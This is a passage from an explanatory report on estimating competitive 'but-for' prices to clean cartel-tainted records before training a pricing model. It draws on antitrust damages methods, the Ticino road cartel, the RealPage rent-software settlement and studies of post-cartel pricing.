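The Ticino cartel shows the risk of relying on one test. Nearly every road builder in the canton took part from January 1999 to March 2005. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) contains a full translation of their written agreement, which had thirteen articles. Members met weekly and shared out contracts mainly by how much work each firm already had and how close it was to the site. Both factors also affect a firm's costs, so the firm with the lowest costs tended to win, as it would have under competition. The agreement also required members to support each cover bid with cost calculations they could justify.

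Imhof and colleagues ran two standard tests on these bids to check whether costs explain how firms bid. The first tests whether two firms' bids still move together after allowing for distance, workload and similar factors, which honest bids should not do. Of 103 pairs of cartel members, 83% passed. The second tests whether firms respond to costs in the same way, and 67% passed. Just 4% of the pairs failed both tests, while 42% failed neither. The second test flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel ended (54%) than during it (33%), although the later sample was small.

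The cartel's bids followed costs closely even while it was raising prices by at least 45%. The cartel rows in the invented log also follow cost, and their rule, 14 + 1.2 × cost, is as simple as 10 + cost. A trainer therefore shouldn't treat a sensible response to cost as a sign that a record is clean.

Imhof and colleagues think, however, that simpler screens on the spread of bids would probably have caught the cartel. The coefficient of variation was much lower during the cartel than afterwards, which supports their view. They recommend using different kinds of test together.

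Comparing bids with the canton's cost estimates would not have exposed the cartel. During the cartel, the lowest bids were close to the engineers' estimates or above them. After it ended, they fell to about 30 percentage points below the estimates. The engineers had probably based their estimates on earlier years' bids, so cartel prices had become the official measure of a reasonable price. A model trained on those bids would repeat the error, and so would a screen that judged bids against the estimates.

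### What one wrong label does

When a tainted record passes as clean, the model copies it directly, and the trainer also uses it to estimate the but-for targets for the other records, which distorts those targets.

Suppose the trainer dates the start of the invented cartel one row too late and so treats the row with a cost of 25 and a price of 44 as clean. A least-squares line fitted to the four supposedly clean rows is then roughly price = 1.8 + 1.49 × cost, while the honest rule is price = 10 + cost.

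| Cost in cartel row | Price charged | Right target | Target after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44 | 35 | 44 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 46.5 |
| 35 | 56 | 45 | 54.0 |

At a cost of 30, the target is 46.5 instead of 40, so about two-thirds of the overcharge remains. Across the three rows, 24.5 of the original 30 in overcharges remains. The remaining overcharge grows with cost because the mislabelled row is at the expensive end of the clean set and makes the line steeper.

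With only three clean rows, the example exaggerates the effect of one mistake. With ten copies of each clean row and only one mislabelled row, the target at a cost of 30 would be 41.1. But a wrong date mislabels every record between the true date and the assumed one. If ten cartel rows were mixed in with the thirty clean ones, the target would be 46.5 again.

Boswijk and colleagues worked out how misdating a cartel affects the estimates. In their simplest case, the competitive price is constant and the cartel adds a fixed amount, so the but-for price is the average price outside the assumed cartel period. If that period misses part of the real one, some cartel prices enter the average and push it up. If it starts too early and ends too late, some competitive prices are counted as cartel prices. This makes the estimated overcharge too small but leaves the but-for price correct. A trainer needs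 only the but-for price, so it is much safer to assume too long a period than to miss part of the real one.

In their fuller model, which includes costs and past prices, the average but-for price is still right when the period is too wide, but the estimated response to each cost is wrong. This happens because they fit one model to all the records, so a trainer who fits only the records outside the period would probably avoid this error.

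For sodium chlorate, using the official dates instead of the estimated ones raised the average but-for price by about 1% and lowered estimated damages by about 28%, partly because the official period was shorter. It also hid how the sellers responded to costs, since electricity and labour costs both had a statistically significant effect on price with the estimated dates but neither did with the official dates. A model trained on targets based on the official dates would have learned little about how to adjust its prices when costs change.

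### Labelling when the dates are uncertain

A trainer with plenty of clean records should therefore leave the doubtful ones out of the clean set. This and the other suggestions here are inferences from the damages literature, which does not discuss training. If the trainer in the example wrongly drops the honest row whose cost is 25, the line through the two remaining clean rows still gives 40 at a cost of 30. However, the highest clean cost is then 20, so the trainer has to extrapolate further to cover the cartel rows. The same reasoning applies to the months just after a cartel ends.

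A trainer should drop a record because of its date or documentary evidence, not simply because its price looks high. Prices vary even without misconduct, so removing the highest ones will make the targets too low. A similar problem arises in court when damages are calculated. Boswijk and colleagues mention a case in which the defendants' economists accused the plaintiffs of choosing a damages period to coincide with a fall in prices.

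Where clean records are scarce, it may be better to weight each record by its estimated probability of being clean. If the row at 44 has a 20% chance of being clean and counts for a fifth of a normal row, the target at a cost of 30 is 42.1. That is better than 46.5 but worse than leaving the row out, so weighting makes sense mainly when the trainer needs the honest records among the doubtful ones. The probability also has to reflect how common misconduct is. With the 83% screen, a flagged tender is 83% likely to be rigged if half of all tenders are, but only 35% likely if a tenth are.

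Labels may also need to differ between firms. A firm outside a cartel can charge more than usual because the cartel's prices are high, which economists call the umbrella effect. Its records are then tainted even though it did nothing wrong.

Finally, the trainer can repeat the estimate with several start dates for the cartel and report all the results. In the log, assuming the cartel began after row 5 gives a target of 48.5 at a cost of 30. Assuming it began after row 4 gives 46.5, and after row 3 or row 2 gives 40. When widening the cartel period no longer changes the targets, the clean set is probably free of the cartel's effects. If the targets keep falling, either some tainted records remain or the market was changing for another reason, and the trainer has to go back to the documents to find out which.

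## Choosing whether to discard, restrict or correct the tainted records

After labelling the three cartel rows in the log as tainted, the trainer can discard them and train the model on the clean rows alone. Alternatively, the trainer can restrict what the model learns from the tainted rows, for instance by using their costs to forecast future costs while hiding their prices. Or the trainer can correct the rows by replacing each price with its but-for target.

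Discarding is the simplest choice, because nobody has to estimate what the seller would have done otherwise. However, misconduct has sometimes survived filtering in experiments with language models. Discarding also requires enough clean records covering the situations the model needs to learn.

### What the clean records cover

The clean rows have costs between 15 and 25, and extending the line through them gives the right prices at higher costs. Real prices are noisier. If honest prices varied around the rule with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of a price estimated from three such rows would be 1.2 at a cost of 20, 3.1 at 30 and 4.4 at 35. With thirty clean rows, ten at each cost, the standard errors at 30 and 35 would fall to 1.0 and 1.4. But however many rows we have with costs of 25 or less, we cannot establish from them that the seller would have kept adding 10 at a cost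 of 35, because it might have accepted a thinner margin to keep its customers.

Some models can't extrapolate. Suppose a model copies the price from the record with the nearest cost. With only the clean rows, it will charge 35 at a cost of 35 and make no profit. With all six rows and corrected prices, it will charge 45. Models built from decision trees have much the same limitation.

Correcting the tainted rows doesn't in itself add evidence, though. If the trainer gets the targets by extending the line through the three clean rows, a straight-line model trained on all six rows after correction will learn price = 10 + cost, which it would have learned from the clean rows alone. The corrected rows add only the assumption that the line continues. They are more useful when the targets draw on something else, such as prices in a similar market, or when the tainted rows contain other information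 worth keeping. This reasoning is an inference and does not come from the damages literature, where experts can't leave out the cartel years because the court needs a figure for them.

Restricting the records makes sense when the misconduct affected only some columns, or when the law allows only some uses of the data. The clearest real example is a settlement about software that recommends rents.

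### The RealPage settlement

RealPage licenses pricing software to landlords. The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The Department alleged in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on applications, leases, renewal offers and occupancy, and that RealPage used the data both to train its models and to recommend rents to the landlords' rivals. It alleged that these arrangements were unlawful agreements to share sensitive information and align prices, and that the software favoured increases because recommendations could rise above a ceiling based on competitors' data but could not fall below a similar floor. In a press release, the Department of Justice (2025) put RealPage's share of its software market at about 80% and alleged that the company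 had unlawfully maintained a monopoly.

RealPage disputes this account. Fortune (2025) reported that its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about the software and said the company believed its past use of nonpublic data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. RealPage settled in November 2025 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. According to Common Dreams, the company stressed that it would pay no financial penalty.

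A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026) reported the approval on 18 May, and *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported it on 19 May. MLex's headline calls the approval final but its summary calls it preliminary. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, describes a final judgment of nearly 40 pages. These dates come from news reports, not the court record, so the judgment may have been formally entered slightly earlier.

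The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which contains the terms the parties submitted to the court, sets different rules for training a model and for running it to produce a recommendation. When the software runs, RealPage generally can't use one landlord's nonpublic data to price a competing landlord's flats. RealPage may train on some of this data, but only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. The Department of Justice explains that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7% of leases are longer. RealPage may therefore treat every lease in a copy of its database as inactive once the copy is 16 months old.

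Rents are subject to a stricter rule. RealPage can't use competitors' nonpublic rents in training, however old they are, except for AI Supply II. This model predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved a renewal offer, so it needs the rent in the offer. RealPage can't use the same rents to calculate a market rent or to rank a property against its competitors.

Any new model trained on competitors' nonpublic data also must not identify geographic effects narrower than the whole country. Three existing models may distinguish between states, which the Department accepted because states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint. RealPage had 180 days from the court's entry of an interim order to retrain its models where necessary, so that every model used only data that met these rules.

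The Department based the terms on the principle that firms should not set prices using insight from their competitors' confidential data. It also stressed that the right limits depend on the industry and the facts, so 12 months isn't necessarily safe for a trainer in another market. If a building has less than two years of its own history and its owner has no comparable building, the settlement lets the software use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area.

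### What an age limit does to old distortions

A minimum age for training records can stop a model from passing current information between rivals. If a landlord cuts its rents this month, competitors can't learn of the cut from a model trained only on leases at least a year old.

But waiting doesn't make a distorted record accurate. If misconduct inflated a rent in 2023, the lease will still show the inflated rent in 2026. Suppose each row in the six-row log is one year and the trainer holds back the latest. A line fitted to the other five rows predicts a price of 48.5 at a cost of 30, slightly more than the 48.2 predicted by a line fitted to all six.

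The distortion disappears only when the training data no longer includes the affected period, and an age limit delays this. Suppose misconduct lasts at least three years and all its effects then stop on one day. The trainer always uses 24 months of records, with the same number from each month.

| Months since the misconduct ended | Tainted share with no age limit | Tainted share with a 12-month age limit |
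|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 50% | 100% |
| 18 | 25% | 75% |
| 24 | 0% | 50% |
| 36 | 0% | 0% |

For the first year after the misconduct ends, the age limit excludes every clean record, so the model learns only from tainted ones. The training data becomes fully clean a year later than without the limit. The RealPage terms also set a minimum age but no maximum, so a company that kept adding new records without dropping old ones would reduce the share of tainted records but never eliminate it.

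The RealPage rules on rents reduce this problem, because most of the models can't learn from competitors' past rents. In addition, the company's three main models predict applications and renewals, not prices. The distortion could still enter the training data through tenants' behaviour. If the Department's allegations are correct, a tenant who received a high renewal offer would have found other landlords asking high rents too, and so had less reason to move. A model trained on those renewals would underestimate how many tenants would leave if the other landlords were competing, much as the firms in Baek and colleagues' simulations underestimated how sensitive their customers were to price. This is an inference about the rules, and nobody has shown that it happens in RealPage's software.

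### Objections to the settlement

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that argues for stronger competition enforcement, sent the Department its objections in February. Its main concern was that RealPage might still be able to coordinate rents, and it did not raise the problem of distortion in old records.

The Institute pointed out that RealPage can train its models on year-old confidential data combined with current local data from public sources, such as the property website Zillow. The limits on age and location might therefore make little practical difference. If the limits did work, the models would be worse at detecting a fall in local demand. The Institute cited evidence that, in weak periods, rents fall faster where many landlords use pricing algorithms. It therefore wondered why RealPage had agreed to limits that should make its product less reliable.

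Another objection was that landlords can coordinate by following the same pricing rule, even if the software uses no confidential data. In the Institute's example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord knows its competitors have probably received similar advice, so it can safely raise rents by 10%, and no restriction on training data would prevent this.

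The Institute also thought the wording was ambiguous enough that RealPage might claim a right to keep using all its customers' live data when the software runs. It wrote that RealPage could use data that a landlord collects on its competitors and enters into the software, both in training and when the software runs. However, the Department of Justice's proposed terms ban using that data in training.

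The Department of Justice received eight public comments and stood by the settlement in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), which the Federal Register published on 8 May. Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government told the court the deal fully resolved the issues.

The Institute asked the Department to keep monitoring rents in the affected markets and to reopen the case if they stayed above the competitive level. This monitoring would also help to detect distorted records. High rents would not show whether the cause was old data or a shared pricing rule, but they would be a reason to investigate.

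### Stricter bans and orders to delete models

The Department of Justice has since proposed a stricter training rule for Willow Bridge, a landlord that was also a defendant. Willow Bridge manages more than 240,000 homes and has its own pricing software. The Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, would bar the company from training that software on outsiders' nonpublic data of any age and from pooling rents from client buildings that have different owners. The accompanying *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that this would reduce the risk of competitors using each other's sensitive data to plan their prices.

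A large exception to the ban lets Willow Bridge use any outside product that complies with the RealPage judgment, including one trained on competitors' older data. In September the Department proposed similar limits on outside software for another property manager, Pinnacle (Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026).

A complete ban on outsiders' data would still leave a landlord's own records available for training. Willow Bridge could train its software on a single owner's past rents, including those set with RealPage's recommendations. If the alleged conduct inflated those rents, the software could learn the inflated pricing without using any competitor's data.

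The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes gone further and required companies to delete the models themselves. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models built with users' photos. The FTC had alleged that the company misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had allegedly collected from children without proper parental consent.

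These orders concern how the companies obtained the data, not the behaviour it recorded. A user's photo may be accurate, but the company had no right to train on it, and editing the photo would not create that right. A cartel member, by contrast, is entitled to keep its sales ledger, but the prices in it include the cartel's overcharge. Deleting a model trained on the ledger would remove the overcharge only until the firm trained a new model on the same prices.

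### Applying the choice to a log

A trainer should therefore check permission before considering accuracy. Suppose the seller's log also contained confidential prices that rivals had shared through the cartel. The trainer should remove that column before estimating any but-for targets. If the estimates used the rivals' prices, the model could learn that information from the targets without ever seeing the column.

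For the seller's own records, the choice depends on the costs the model will face. If costs will stay between 15 and 25, the clean rows cover the range and discarding the tainted ones is probably best. If costs are likely to reach 35, the trainer needs some estimate of honest prices at that level, and correcting the tainted rows makes that estimate explicit, so others can check it. If no estimate is credible, it may be safer to restrict the model to costs of 25 or less and have a person set prices when costs are higher.

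The original record should be kept even if it is discarded from the training set. The cartel's customers may need it to prove their losses, and the firm may have a legal duty to preserve it. The trainer may need it too, because a better estimate of the cartel's dates or effects would change which rows count as tainted and what their targets should be.

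## Estimating acceptable behaviour from the periods before and after

To correct the three cartel rows in the log, a trainer needs but-for targets, which should be 35, 40 and 45. The before-after method estimates these targets from the same market's records before or after the misconduct. McCrary and Rubinfeld (2009), in *Measuring Benchmark Damages in Antitrust Litigation*, describe this method as the most common way to calculate damages. They call it the benchmark approach, though many economists use that name only for comparisons with other markets.

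### Why plain averages mislead

The simplest version compares average prices, as the buyers of steam turbine generators did. In the log this gives an average overcharge of 20, but the true figure is 10 because higher costs account for the rest. Taking 20 off each cartel price gives targets of 24, 30 and 36 for goods that cost 25, 30 and 35, so a model trained on them would do little better than break even.

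Plain averages are less risky when a cartel is short-lived. Harrington mentions an Austrian cartel of driving schools that lasted two months. The Bundesarbeitskammer, which represents Austrian employees, put the customers' loss at 22%, the difference between the cartel's price and the average price afterwards. Costs probably changed little in so short a time. They can change a lot over several years, so economists then use regression to separate their effect on prices from the cartel's.

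### Three ways to adjust for cost

Inderst and Milde (2022), in *A Practical Review of Methods to Estimate Overcharges Using Linear Regression*, compare three regressions. The forecasting approach fits a line to the clean rows only:

price = a + b × cost + remainder

The remainder is the part of a price that the line doesn't explain. In the log, least squares gives a = 10 and b = 1, with no remainders. Putting the cartel rows' costs into this line gives targets of 35, 40 and 45, so the average overcharge is 10.

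The dummy-variable approach fits one model to all six rows. It adds a flag, D, which equals 1 in the cartel rows and 0 in the clean ones:

price = g + k × cost + f × D + remainder

This version has a single dummy, so it assumes that the cartel added the same amount, f, to every price and didn't change how prices respond to cost. The model fits one slope to both periods, 1.1, which lies between the honest seller's 1 and the cartel's 1.2. The average price rose by 20 between the two periods, and the model attributes 1.1 × 10 = 11 of that to cost and the other 9 to the cartel. The constant g is 8. Switching the dummy off gives targets of 35.5, 41 and 46.5.

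The third regression lets the response to cost differ between the two periods. It does so with an interaction, which is the flag multiplied by the cost:

price = a + b × cost + d × D + c × D × cost + remainder

Here a = 10, b = 1, d = 4 and c = 0.2. The overcharge is 4 + 0.2 × cost, which gives 9, 10 and 11 in the three cartel rows.

| Cost in cartel row | Price charged | Target from plain averages | Forecasting | Single dummy | Dummy with interaction |
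|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44 | 24 | 35 | 35.5 | 35 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| 35 | 56 | 36 | 45 | 46.5 | 45 |
| Average overcharge | | 20 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Forecasting and the model with an interaction would give the same targets in any log if they used the same explanatory factors. When D is 0, the terms with d and c vanish, so the clean rows alone determine a and b. The model therefore fits one line to the clean rows and another to the cartel rows.

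The two approaches also agree on the average overcharge. The remainders from a least-squares line sum to zero, so the line passes through the point of average cost and average price. The average cartel price is therefore (a + d) + (b + c) × average cost, and the average forecast is a + b × average cost. The difference is d + c × average cost, which in the log is 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.

This agreement on the average holds only if every sale counts equally. Damages depend on the number of units sold, and customers tend to buy less when a price is unusually high. Sales priced above the line fitted to the cartel period therefore get less weight, and forecasting underestimates the total overcharge. When McCrary and Rubinfeld simulated such a market, forecasting was about 2% too low, the model with an interaction was almost exactly right, and the model with a single dummy was off by about 9%. *Measuring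 Benchmark Damages in Antitrust Litigation* (Deng, 2020), a later paper with the same main title as theirs, found that forecasting may be more reliable when some of the usual statistical assumptions fail. This dispute matters little for training a model, because it concerns the total overcharge and not the predicted clean price.

The single dummy's error matters more. At the costs in the cartel rows, the cartel's rule exceeds the clean rule by 10 on average. At the lower costs in the clean rows, it would exceed it by only 8. The model allows for only one overcharge, and in this log it estimates 9, exactly halfway between the two. Inderst and Milde show that when the response to cost changes, a single dummy gets the average overcharge right only if average costs are the same in both periods, in which case comparing plain averages would also work.

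Analysts often choose the single dummy because they have too few records for anything else. In Inderst and Milde's example, a model with 15 explanatory factors and a full set of interactions has 32 coefficients to estimate. They suggest leaving out some minor factors and keeping the interaction for an important cost. A trainer with a short log could do the same.

### Costs that the honest seller never faced

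Two of the three targets, 40 and 45, still depend on the assumption that the clean line continues beyond a cost of 25. Fitting the model with an interaction to all six rows doesn't help, because its a and b still come only from the clean rows.

The regression with a single dummy uses the cartel rows to estimate how price responds to cost, so it has data for costs up to 35. But those rows reflect cartel pricing, so the estimated slope is 1.1 instead of 1. A trainer has to choose between extrapolating from honest behaviour and using data from dishonest behaviour. Even a few clean records with high costs, perhaps from after the cartel, would help more than a better regression.

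Products can also fall outside the clean range. If the seller introduced a larger pack during the cartel and later withdrew it, there is no clean record of its price, so forecasting can't account for it. A dummy model can estimate how much more the seller charged for the larger pack, but Inderst and Milde warn that the estimate is unbiased only if the cartel didn't affect that difference.

### Which changes to blame on the cartel

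The cartel in the log responded more steeply to cost, but in theory other cartels could respond less steeply. Inderst and Milde note that a textbook monopolist typically passes on less of a cost increase than competing firms do. Colluding firms may pass on more, for instance if they use rising costs as a cue to raise prices together. The response can also change for reasons unrelated to the cartel, such as a change in competition among the firms that buy the product. An honest seller would then have changed its response too, and the trainer should leave that change in the targets.

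The interaction makes this possible by separating the change in slope from the rest of the overcharge. Inderst and Milde suggest that if the cartel didn't cause the change in slope, the analyst should count only d as overcharge. In the log, that gives an overcharge of 4 and targets of 40, 46 and 52.

However, d is the gap between the two lines at a cost of zero, so it depends on where the cost scale starts. If the trainer recorded each cost as an amount above 20, the same two lines would give d = 8 and targets of 36, 42 and 48. A trainer who wants to excuse the steeper slope therefore needs outside evidence of what changed and the cost at which it began to matter.

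Adding factors also makes it easier for an analyst to reach a convenient answer. McCrary and Rubinfeld point out that adding enough irrelevant factors can always bring the estimated damages down to zero. They suggest using data from before the cartel to choose the factors, then fitting the dummy model to the full log. They also warn against including factors that the cartel changed, such as the list prices discussed earlier.

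### The unexplained part of each price

Every price in the log lies exactly on one of two lines, but real prices don't. Suppose a longer log has the same two lines and also includes a sale made during the cartel, with a cost of 30 and a price of 53. The cartel's line predicts a price of 50 for that sale, which leaves a remainder of 3, while the clean line predicts 40.

The forecasting approach counts the whole gap of 13 as overcharge, so the target is 40. In the model with an interaction, the overcharge at that cost is 10, so the target is 43. Both approaches use the same clean line and differ only in whether they attribute the remaining 3 to the cartel. This choice probably matters more for training than the choice of regression.

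The right price is 43 if the extra 3 paid for overnight delivery, which an honest seller would also have charged for, but 40 if the seller got the extra 3 because the cartel had left this customer with nowhere else to buy. Adding the remainder back to the target preserves legitimate variation in prices, but it may also preserve misconduct.

American lawyers have been arguing about a version of this problem in cartel cases. Before customers can sue together as a class, they may have to show that the cartel harmed all or nearly all of them. Their experts often use a method called in-sample prediction. They fit a dummy model, set the cartel dummy to zero to predict each price, and count a sale as overcharged if the actual price was higher. *Why This Popular Class Cert. Approach Doesn't Measure Up* (Saravia and Ramsey, 2025) lists ten cases between 2012 and 2024 in which an expert used this method.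 The experts found that at least 93% of customers were harmed, and the courts certified the class every time. According to CRA's *Residual doubts* (2025), a federal court in Illinois certified two more classes in January 2025, in a case about turkey prices where the method was again at issue.

Saravia and Ramsey object that the method counts everything the regression can't explain as an effect of the conduct. In their example, two customers pay 12 and 10 dollars during an alleged cartel that had no effect, and two others pay 12 and 10 dollars outside the cartel period. The predicted price is 11 dollars, so the method finds that the first customer overpaid by a dollar. If the cartel had no effect and the unexplained part of a price is as often positive as negative, a customer with five purchases has a 97% chance of appearing to have overpaid at least once. Both economists worked for the defence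 in one of the ten cases. An (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Estimating common impact in class action litigation* that a two-step method of this kind can estimate overcharges for individual customers.

A trainer who uses forecasts as targets makes the same assumption as the plaintiffs' experts. In the four-customer example, the right targets for the two customers in the alleged cartel are the prices they paid, 12 and 10, but the forecast is 11 for both. Adding the remainders back to the forecasts gives the right targets, because in this example the remainders had nothing to do with the cartel.

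Gupta and Lux (2025), in *Surfacing the Hidden Assumptions of the In-Sample Prediction Method*, show algebraically that a forecast of the but-for price, which is what a customer would have paid without the cartel, has two sources of error. The first is error in the regression's coefficients, which shrinks as the data grow, as long as the model is right. The second is the combined effect of influences on price that the regression leaves out, which doesn't shrink. In their simulations, with a million sales and a regression that explained at least 96% of the variation in price, the method still wrongly classed 7% to 23% of sales as overcharged.

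Under the cartel, the effect of the omitted influences is u, which may differ from v. Adding the remainder back puts u into the target instead of v, so the target is off by the difference between them. If u and v have the same variance, keeping the remainder gives a smaller average squared error than dropping it when their correlation is above one half. Gupta and Lux consider a positive correlation more plausible than a negative one, since some influences are unrelated to the cartel and would affect both prices. But nobody can measure the correlation, because each sale has only one price, set either with the cartel or without it.

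The effect of keeping the remainders depends on what data the trained model uses. A linear model that uses only the factors in the regression will learn the same rule with or without them, because the remainders in the cartel rows average zero and have no linear relationship with cost. A model that also uses delivery notes or customers' names can learn from the remainders. It might learn the charge for overnight delivery, or which customers the cartel overcharged most. Without the remainders, it would learn from the corrected rows that overnight delivery is free.

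A sensible trainer would move as much as possible out of the remainder and into the regression. If overnight delivery also added 3 to the price in the clean records, the trainer can include it as a factor and keep it in the targets. Inderst and Milde suggest checking whether remainders during a cartel rise whenever an input cost does. If they do, the cartel may have been using cost increases as cues, which gives the analyst a reason to count the remainders as overcharge and the trainer a reason to remove them from the targets. None of the economists discusses training, so applying the check there is an inference.

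### When customers paid different overcharges

Some differences between customers follow a pattern that the analyst can estimate. *Quantifying harm in the presence of heterogeneous effects of an infringement* (Ball, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cartel of flour millers that adds 0.10 euros a kilo to the price of regular flour and 0.30 euros to that of wholemeal. The two types sell equally during the cartel, so the average overcharge is 0.20 euros a kilo. After the cartel ends, regular flour makes up 80% of sales.

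A regression with a single cartel dummy estimates an overcharge of 0.15 euros, even with a control for the type of flour. This is too low because regular flour, which had the smaller overcharge, is more common in the clean period and so gets too much weight. A trainer who took 0.15 off every cartel price would price regular flour 0.05 too low and leave wholemeal 0.15 too high. Taking off the true average of 0.20 would price regular flour 0.10 too low and still leave wholemeal 0.10 too high.

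Ball and colleagues, who work at an economics consultancy, recommend either including an interaction term between the cartel and the type of flour or running a separate regression for each type. Both methods give the correct figures of 0.10 and 0.30. But the analyst has to know which groups to separate, and these may be less obvious in a real market than two types of flour.

A causal forest can search for the groups automatically. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed it from the random forest, the kind of program Wallimann and colleagues used to screen bids. Each tree divides the records where the estimated effect differs most between the two parts. The usual version uses one set of records to choose the divisions and another to estimate the effects, to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones. Ball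 and colleagues caution that causal forests need a lot of data and that their results can be hard to interpret.

A trainer may be able to avoid the problem, because the overcharge is only a means of finding the but-for price. In the flour example, costs and demand stay the same, so the clean price of each type of flour is already the right target, however much the cartel added to it. A forecast from clean records has to account for whatever makes honest prices differ, but not for which customers the cartel overcharged most. Each customer's overcharge matters again if the trainer wants to keep the remainders, because the trainer must then subtract an estimated overcharge from each price.

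### When prices stay high after a cartel

These calculations all assume that misconduct did not affect the records treated as clean. Records from after a cartel are often the easiest to get, and the end of a cartel is usually easier to date than the start, but prices may take a long time to fall after the cartel ends.

The world's major vitamin makers pleaded guilty in 1999 to fixing prices since 1990 and paid fines of more than 1.6 billion dollars worldwide, according to Cornerstone Research's *In re Vitamins Antitrust Litigation*. For the lawsuits that followed, the economist Douglas Bernheim estimated what prices would have been without the cartel. According to Harrington, Bernheim fitted prices from outside the cartel period to raw material costs, chemical industry wages and exchange rates, then forecast prices for the cartel years.

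Bernheim decided how much post-cartel data to use based on the number of suppliers. In markets with three or more, he dropped the first 12 months after the cartel, since firms might still have been moving from collusion to competition. In markets with two, he dropped all the post-cartel data, because two firms can more easily keep prices high without talking to each other (tacit collusion). For choline chloride, an additive with little data outside the cartel period, he dropped only three months.

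Later evidence supports treating the two-supplier markets differently. *Effects of the Vitamins Cartels*, a book chapter, reports that prices took 12 to 36 months to reach their new low in every vitamin market except two. In those two, both carotenoid markets with two suppliers each, prices showed no sign of weakening after three years. The same figures suggest that a 12-month gap was too short for some of the other markets.

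Dropping the early months after a cartel ends isn't always practical. Imhof and colleagues estimated the overcharge in the Ticino road-building cartel from 183 tenders during the cartel period and only 40 afterwards. Those 40 all fell between April 2005 and April 2006, so dropping the first 12 months would have left about one month of clean tenders.

### Why former cartel members may keep prices high

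Harrington showed in a formal model that firms have a reason to keep prices high after a cartel ends, even if they compete independently. Their new prices may be used as evidence of what they would have charged without the cartel, so high prices can reduce the damages they owe.

In the model, an expert estimates the but-for price as a weighted average of prices before and after the cartel. Each former cartel member sets its price to maximise its current profit minus the damages it expects to pay. A small increase above the price that would normally earn the most profit costs the firm almost nothing, because profit is flat at its peak, but it reduces the damages on every unit the firm sold during the cartel. The firm will therefore raise its price at least a little.

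An invented market shows how large this effect can be. Two former cartel members each have a unit cost of 30, and each sells 350 − 15 × its own price + 10 × the other's price. Each would charge 40 if they competed with no damages to pay, and 50 if they colluded. These are the clean and cartel prices in the log at a unit cost of 30.

Suppose each firm owes damages on 320 units and expects the expert to give the two periods equal weight. If one firm raises its price by 1, the average price after the cartel rises by 0.5 and the estimated but-for price rises by 0.25, which saves the firm 80 in damages. Going from 40 to 41 costs it only 15 in profit, so it raises its price. When one firm charges more, the other loses fewer customers by doing the same. Both stop at 44, where another increase of 1 would cost 95 in profit and save only 80 in damages.

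The expert now averages a price of 40 from before the cartel with a price of 44 from after it, both for a cost of 30. The estimated but-for price is 42, so the overcharge appears to be 8 instead of 10. A model trained on a target of 42 would keep a fifth of the true overcharge. If the trainer had only records from after the cartel, the target would be 44 and the model would keep two-fifths.

The effect is larger when the cartel lasted longer, because the firm owes damages on more units. It is also larger when there are fewer firms, because each has more influence on the average. In one set of Harrington's calculations, for fairly similar products, prices after the cartel were 45% above the competitive level with two firms, 15% with four and 4% with eight.

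The theory was prompted by a real cartel in graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use to melt scrap. The price rose from about $1.00 a pound before the cartel to $1.56. Two years after the cartel ended, it was still $1.21, and Harrington found that input costs didn't explain the difference. But tacit collusion could have kept the price high, or competition before the cartel could have been unusually intense. Harrington couldn't test the theory on this case because most of the customers' lawsuits were settled privately on undisclosed dates.

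### Choosing between earlier and later records

Records from before the cartel avoid this incentive, since the firms weren't yet facing damages. But the records may be old. Harrington cites studies in which cartels lasted four to eight years on average, and costs, products and customers can all change in that time. Sometimes the period just before a cartel was also unusual. The price of citric acid fell from about 80 cents a pound to 60 in the 18 months before its makers formed a cartel, then returned to 80 in the next 18. If a price war drove them to collude, 60 cents was probably less than they would normally have charged, and a model trained on those prices would price too low.

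Harrington warns against using later records only when their prices are low, since choosing records by price biases the estimate downwards. One alternative is to test for a structural break at the date when the cartel supposedly ended. If the test finds no change, collusion may have continued and the analyst should leave the later data out. Even if it finds a clear change, the later prices may still be too high, because firms that had stopped colluding could be keeping prices up to reduce damages.

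Harrington's other remedy is to estimate each firm's but-for price from earlier data and the other firms' later prices, excluding the firm's own later prices. A firm then gains nothing by raising its price. This works only if the firms know the rule in advance. In the invented market, both firms charged 44 because they expected the expert to use their prices. Replacing one firm's prices with the other's would therefore not change the estimate.

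The same incentive can affect any log made by people who know that their conduct will set the standard. Suppose an authority plans to fine a courier company for speeding, based on how much faster its drivers went in the past than they do now. The company would save money if its drivers kept speeding. But the drivers might slow down more than usual because they know someone is checking. A model trained on those records could be too cautious, which is safer than learning to speed but still not normal driving.

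Training can create this incentive even where nobody owes damages. A firm that knows its current prices will become the targets for its next pricing model has a reason to raise them now, so that the model can charge more later. Nobody appears to have studied this, but it follows from Harrington's reasoning. The trainer should therefore find out when people made each supposedly clean record, whether they knew how others would use it and what they stood to gain.

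When the log has clean records from both periods, it also makes sense to estimate the targets from each period separately before combining them. In the invented market, the estimate is 40 from the earlier records and 44 from the later ones. Averaging them to 42 obscures the difference, and 42 is wrong if the firms were pricing with damages in mind.

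## Estimating acceptable behaviour from other markets, other groups or an economic model

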